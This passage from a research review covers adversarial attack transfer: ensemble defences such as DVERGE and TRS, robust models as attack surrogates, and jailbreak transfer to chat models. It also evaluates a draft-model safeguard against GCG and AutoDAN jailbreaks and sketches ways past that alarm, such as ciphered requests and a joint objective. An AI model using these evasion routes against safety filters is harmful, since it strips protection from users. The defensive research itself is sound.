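where $\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{F})$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, a measure of how spread out it is. Without the entropy term, the best solution is for every member to put all its probability on the true label, so that ADP changes nothing.

Pang and colleagues report that ADP made ensembles more robust on handwritten digits and small photographs without lowering their ordinary accuracy. But ADP only controls what members predict for unaltered images. Two members can disagree about whether a cat looks more like a dog or a truck and still have nearby decision boundaries, so one change to the image may stop both from predicting "cat". *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) chose ADP for independent testing because attacks built on a surrogate should fail if ADP really reduces transfer. The paper notes that ADP's developers had not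 tried its adaptive attack, in which the attacker cannot access the defence's parameters.

In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained such ensembles of three small networks on CIFAR-10, attacked one member at a time with pixel changes of about 8 steps out of 255, and measured how often successful attacks transferred to the other members. Between members of an ADP ensemble, 60% to 70% transferred. With GAL, an alternative that pushes the members' gradients apart, more than 80% transferred between two of the three members.

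Their own method works on the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. Take a photograph $x$ of a cat and another, $x_s$, of a ship. DVERGE searches near the ship for an image $x'$ to which a hidden layer $f_j^l$ of member $j$ responds as it does to the cat:

$$x'_{f_j^l} = \arg\min_{z}\big\|f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x)\big\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

To a person $x'$ is a ship, but member $j$ will probably call it a cat. Training then teaches every other member to label it "ship", its true label $y_s$:

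$$\min_{f_i}\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{j\ne i} L_{f_i}\big(x'_{f_j^l},\, y_s\big)$$

DVERGE trains each member of an ensemble to ignore the fragile patterns that mislead the other members, though each may still rely on fragile patterns of its own. This reduces ordinary accuracy less than adversarial training, which pushes a model away from all fragile patterns. Only 3% to 6% of successful attacks transferred between members of a DVERGE ensemble.

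Yang and colleagues then attacked whole ensembles with surrogates they had not used in training. They made 30 attacked versions of each image and counted it as correct only if the ensemble labelled all 30 correctly. DVERGE beat ADP, GAL and an ordinary ensemble on this test and under direct attack, and its results improved as they added members. But they describe its resistance to direct attacks as still quite low. Each member still has its own weaknesses, and an attacker who has the weights can search for one change that fools them all, much as Zou and colleagues searched for one suffix against four chat models.

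Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised both ordinary accuracy and resistance to transferred attacks, but made the ensemble easier to break with large direct attacks. Yang and colleagues attributed this to limited capacity, since a network that learns more of one kind of pattern has less room for the other.

*TRS* (2021) offers a theoretical reason why pushing gradients apart is not enough. Suppose an attack $\delta$ of length $\epsilon$ follows the surrogate's gradient. If the target's gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the target's loss after the attack satisfies

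$$\ell(x+\delta) \le \ell(x) + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\epsilon^2$$

When the two gradients are perpendicular, the middle term vanishes, leaving only the curvature term, which can be large if $\beta$ is large. Two classifiers can therefore have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have decision boundaries that are close together. This may be why untargeted attacks transferred so easily between Liu and colleagues' ImageNet networks, whose gradients were nearly perpendicular.

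The TRS ("transferability reduced smooth") method trains an ensemble of models while penalising both the similarity of their gradients and the curvature of their losses. Its paper reports that these ensembles were more robust than six earlier kinds under eight direct attacks, on images of digits and two sets of small photographs.

Such results need careful interpretation, because a defence that resists standard attacks may fail against one designed for it. Yang and colleagues cite a 2020 study of adaptive attacks as evidence that earlier diversity-trained ensembles remained highly vulnerable. Their main test of DVERGE used surrogates trained in the ordinary way, but they also ran a harder test in which the attacker knows the defence and trains the surrogate ensemble with DVERGE too.

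### Robust classifiers make better surrogates

All of these methods measure a defence by its effect on the defended model. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested how useful a defended model is to someone attacking a different one. They took 36 image architectures, each with a standard version and an adversarially trained one. For the transfer test they used eight surrogates (both versions of four small architectures) and 16 targets (both versions of eight larger ones). They used each surrogate to alter 2,000 ImageNet photographs, shifting pixel values by up to 16 steps out of 255.

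The table shows the targets' average accuracy. The averages with no attack come from the accuracies that Awad and colleagues list for each target.

| Surrogate | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy more in both groups of targets than attacks from standard surrogates did. Against robust targets, standard surrogates lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points and robust surrogates by 51. Small surrogates also worked against much larger targets. Attacks built on a robust MobileNetV2 with 3.5 million parameters cut the accuracy of a robust EfficientNetV2-L, which has 119 million, from 66.5% to 12.1%.

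Attacks built on robust surrogates lowered accuracy by about the same amount on standard targets (52 points) and robust targets (51 points). Awad and colleagues stress that robust models are especially vulnerable to one another, because the 13.2% is the lowest figure in the table, but that figure mostly reflects the robust targets' lower starting accuracy. Against standard targets, robust surrogates lowered accuracy by only about 6 points more than standard surrogates did, and standard surrogates sometimes did better when surrogate and target came from the same family. For example, attacks built on a standard DenseNet121 reduced a standard DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.5%, while attacks built on a robust DenseNet121 reduced it to 12.0%.

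To explain the effect, they looked at which pixels influenced each classifier's answer. For a photograph of an ostrich, a robust DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background. An attack on the robust classifier has to disturb the parts that make the bird look like an ostrich, and most other classifiers use those parts too. This explanation rests on a few example pictures, but it fits the theory of fragile features, since adversarial training removes quirks that an attack might otherwise exploit.

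Awad and colleagues trained their robust models to withstand changes of 2 pixel steps and then tested transfer with changes of 16. All eight robust targets had dropped to between 6% and 13% accuracy under a direct attack of 5 steps, so none was robust in any useful sense at 16. Changes that large may also simply damage the picture, which could explain some of the transfer that Mao and colleagues measured on commercial services. The experiment by Awad and colleagues doesn't show whether robust surrogates keep their advantage at strengths that the targets can withstand.

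The kind of adversarial training also affects how good a surrogate the classifier makes. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, attacks built on the classifier with the spoiled gradient made Inception v4 misclassify 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for attacks built on the ordinary Inception v3. Awad and colleagues used a method whose repeated steps leave the classifier less room to hide its gradient. A defence gives attackers a better surrogate if it changes what the classifier relies on, but not if it works by hiding gradients.

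### What releasing a robust open model does

Publishing a robust model protects the people who use it but may make other developers' models easier to attack. Under the added-risk calculation for open releases, two models of equal size and skill could therefore add very different amounts of risk to a closed target, and the more robust one could add more.

Withholding robust image classifiers would achieve little, because attackers can train their own cheaply and Awad and colleagues have published all of theirs. Robust chat models are much more expensive to make, so attackers depend on what developers release. There is some evidence that robust chat models also make good surrogates, since Llama 2 and gpt-oss-120B were both hard to break and good surrogates.

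The effect has a limit with chat models, because a surrogate is useless to an attacker who can't break it. Meade and colleagues got almost no transfer from the preference-optimised models, which their searches hardly broke. The most useful surrogate is probably one that is hard but possible to break. This is a poor argument for releasing open models with weak safety training, because such a model answers harmful requests itself and the attacker doesn't need to transfer anything.

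### A small model as an alarm

Transfer can also help a defender. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, presented in May 2026, proposes sending every request to a very small model before the large one sees it. The small model writes $b$ draft replies, a safety classifier marks each as safe ($\ell_i = 0$) or unsafe ($\ell_i = 1$), and the system blocks the request if

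$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\ell_i > \tau$$

In the main tests $b$ was 20 and $\tau$ was 0.15, so four unsafe drafts were enough to block a request. This low threshold is meant to catch jailbreaks that work only some of the time on the small model. Ordinary requests almost never led to an unsafe draft, so even a few suggest an attack.

The researchers built jailbreaks with GCG and AutoDAN on three open models from 2024 (Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 72B and Phi-3 medium). OPT-125M or SmolLM-135M wrote the drafts, and Llama Guard 2 judged them. For comparison, the researchers also used Llama Guard 2 in the two ordinary ways, on the request alone and on the request together with the large model's finished reply.

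With OPT-125M, reading the drafts reduced the share of jailbreaks that got through by an average of 32% compared with reading the request alone, and by 17% compared with reading the finished reply. The 17% average had a standard deviation of 45%, so the drafts must have done worse than the finished reply in some tests. The system let through 98% of ordinary requests, the same as Llama Guard 2 alone. It took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject a jailbreak, while waiting for the large model's reply took more than five minutes in the slowest case.

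The gain averaged 57% for GCG's suffixes but only 8% for AutoDAN's readable prompts, and most AutoDAN jailbreaks worked on the small models less than 20% of the time. Readable prompts transfer best to closed models, so the alarm helps least against the attacks most likely to work on them.

Transfer is also a doubtful explanation for the results. OPT-125M has no safety training, so its drafts may just reveal what the user is asking for. That would still be useful, and it would explain why the lack of safety training is an advantage. SmolLM2, a newer small model, was much less sensitive to the jailbreaks. A test with plain harmful requests would separate the two explanations. The ordinary requests came from general writing and reasoning tasks, so the 98% doesn't measure how often the alarm would block a legitimate question about a subject like poisons.

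Nobody has tested this defence against an attacker who knows about it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* writes down what such an attacker would minimise:

$$-\log p_{\text{target}}(x^{\star}\mid x) + \lambda \log p_{\text{draft}}(x^{\star}\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $x^{\star}$ is the harmful opening and $\lambda$ is the weight given to evading the alarm. The attacker searches for a prompt that makes the opening likely on the target and unlikely on the small model. The paper argues that this would be hard because the two models divide text into different tokens, but it reports no experiment. Zou and colleagues already searched across models with different tokenisers, though less neatly, and an attacker who rewrites readable prompts needs no gradients.

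Attackers have a simpler way past the alarm when the draft model is much less capable than the model it protects. If they write the request in a cipher that a frontier model can read but a model with 125 million parameters can't, the drafts will be nonsense and the classifier will mark them safe. A more capable draft model would narrow that gap, but it would cost more to run and would probably have safety training of its own.

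### Separate classifiers and borrowed suffixes

A classifier that screens requests or replies can stop a transferred attack even when the chat model shares the surrogate's weakness. The attacker has optimised the prompt to make a chat model comply, and has no reason to expect it to fool a model trained for a different task. Llama Guard 2, reading only the request, caught 71.6% of the AutoDAN jailbreaks built on Llama 3 70B. If transferred jailbreaks worked on 20% of requests, and the filter missed 28.4% of jailbreaks whether or not they worked, the success rate would fall to about 6%. The rate could be higher in practice, because a prompt that disguises its purpose well might get past both the filter and the chat model.

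A filter that checks the reply as well as the prompt is harder to attack, because the attacker has to make the chat model produce harmful text that doesn't look harmful. However, checking the reply either delays it or means that the system may have to withdraw an answer the user has begun to read.

Neither of these Llama Guard tests involved an attacker trying to fool the filter. The agents in *Claudini* did try to fool one, OpenAI's open-weight filter, and had access to its weights. Their best method got far more harmful requests past it than existing methods did. Against a private filter, the part of the attack that fools the filter would also have to transfer, and no published test measures how well attacks transfer from open filters to private ones. Outsiders also can't tell how much filters helped the two models that held up in Timm and colleagues' leaderboard.

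Developers could also copy ensemble adversarial training and train a chat model on suffixes found on other companies' open models. Howe and colleagues came closest to testing this, but they trained text classifiers on GCG attacks against the classifiers themselves. They found that attackers had the advantage. Each time the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep GCG's success rate on a spam classifier at 2% by less than doubling their own. This was true of every model size they studied, though this advantage shrank as the models grew.

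The original reason for borrowing attacks may be weaker for text. A model could learn to make its gradients useless to GCG, but random swaps, which don't need gradients, worked at least as well in Hofer and colleagues' tests. Borrowed suffixes would add variety. A simple experiment would be to train a model on suffixes from one group of open models, test it on suffixes from another, and then let an attacker search the defended model directly. None of the language-model studies described here has done this.

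### Whether frontier developers can choose to be different

DVERGE shows that models trained on the same data can have different weaknesses. The models in its ensemble all learned from the same CIFAR-10 images but shared few successful attacks. However, the method requires training the models together, each on the others' fragile patterns, and competing companies won't give each other that access. DVERGE's networks are also tiny, whereas running several frontier models on every request would multiply the cost of each reply.

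Models seem to end up similar unless developers deliberately make them different, because frontier developers train on much of the same web and some also use text that other companies' models wrote. If Huh and colleagues are right that models converge, this similarity will grow with scale.

Companies' models already differ somewhat, because each company decides what its models refuse and which attacks it trains them on. Those differences could shrink if developers adopted the same public collections of jailbreaks or the same filters. Awad and colleagues worry that wide adoption of one successful defence might similarly teach many image classifiers to depend on the same features.

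A closed developer can still make its model differ from open ones on its own. Like attackers, it has the weights of every open model, so it can build attacks on each important new release and train its model to resist them before attackers try them. It can also check whether its model has become more similar to an open one. Tramèr and colleagues' experience suggests that this protection would last only until someone found a better way to build transferable attacks, so the developer would have to repeat the work for new attack methods as well as new models.
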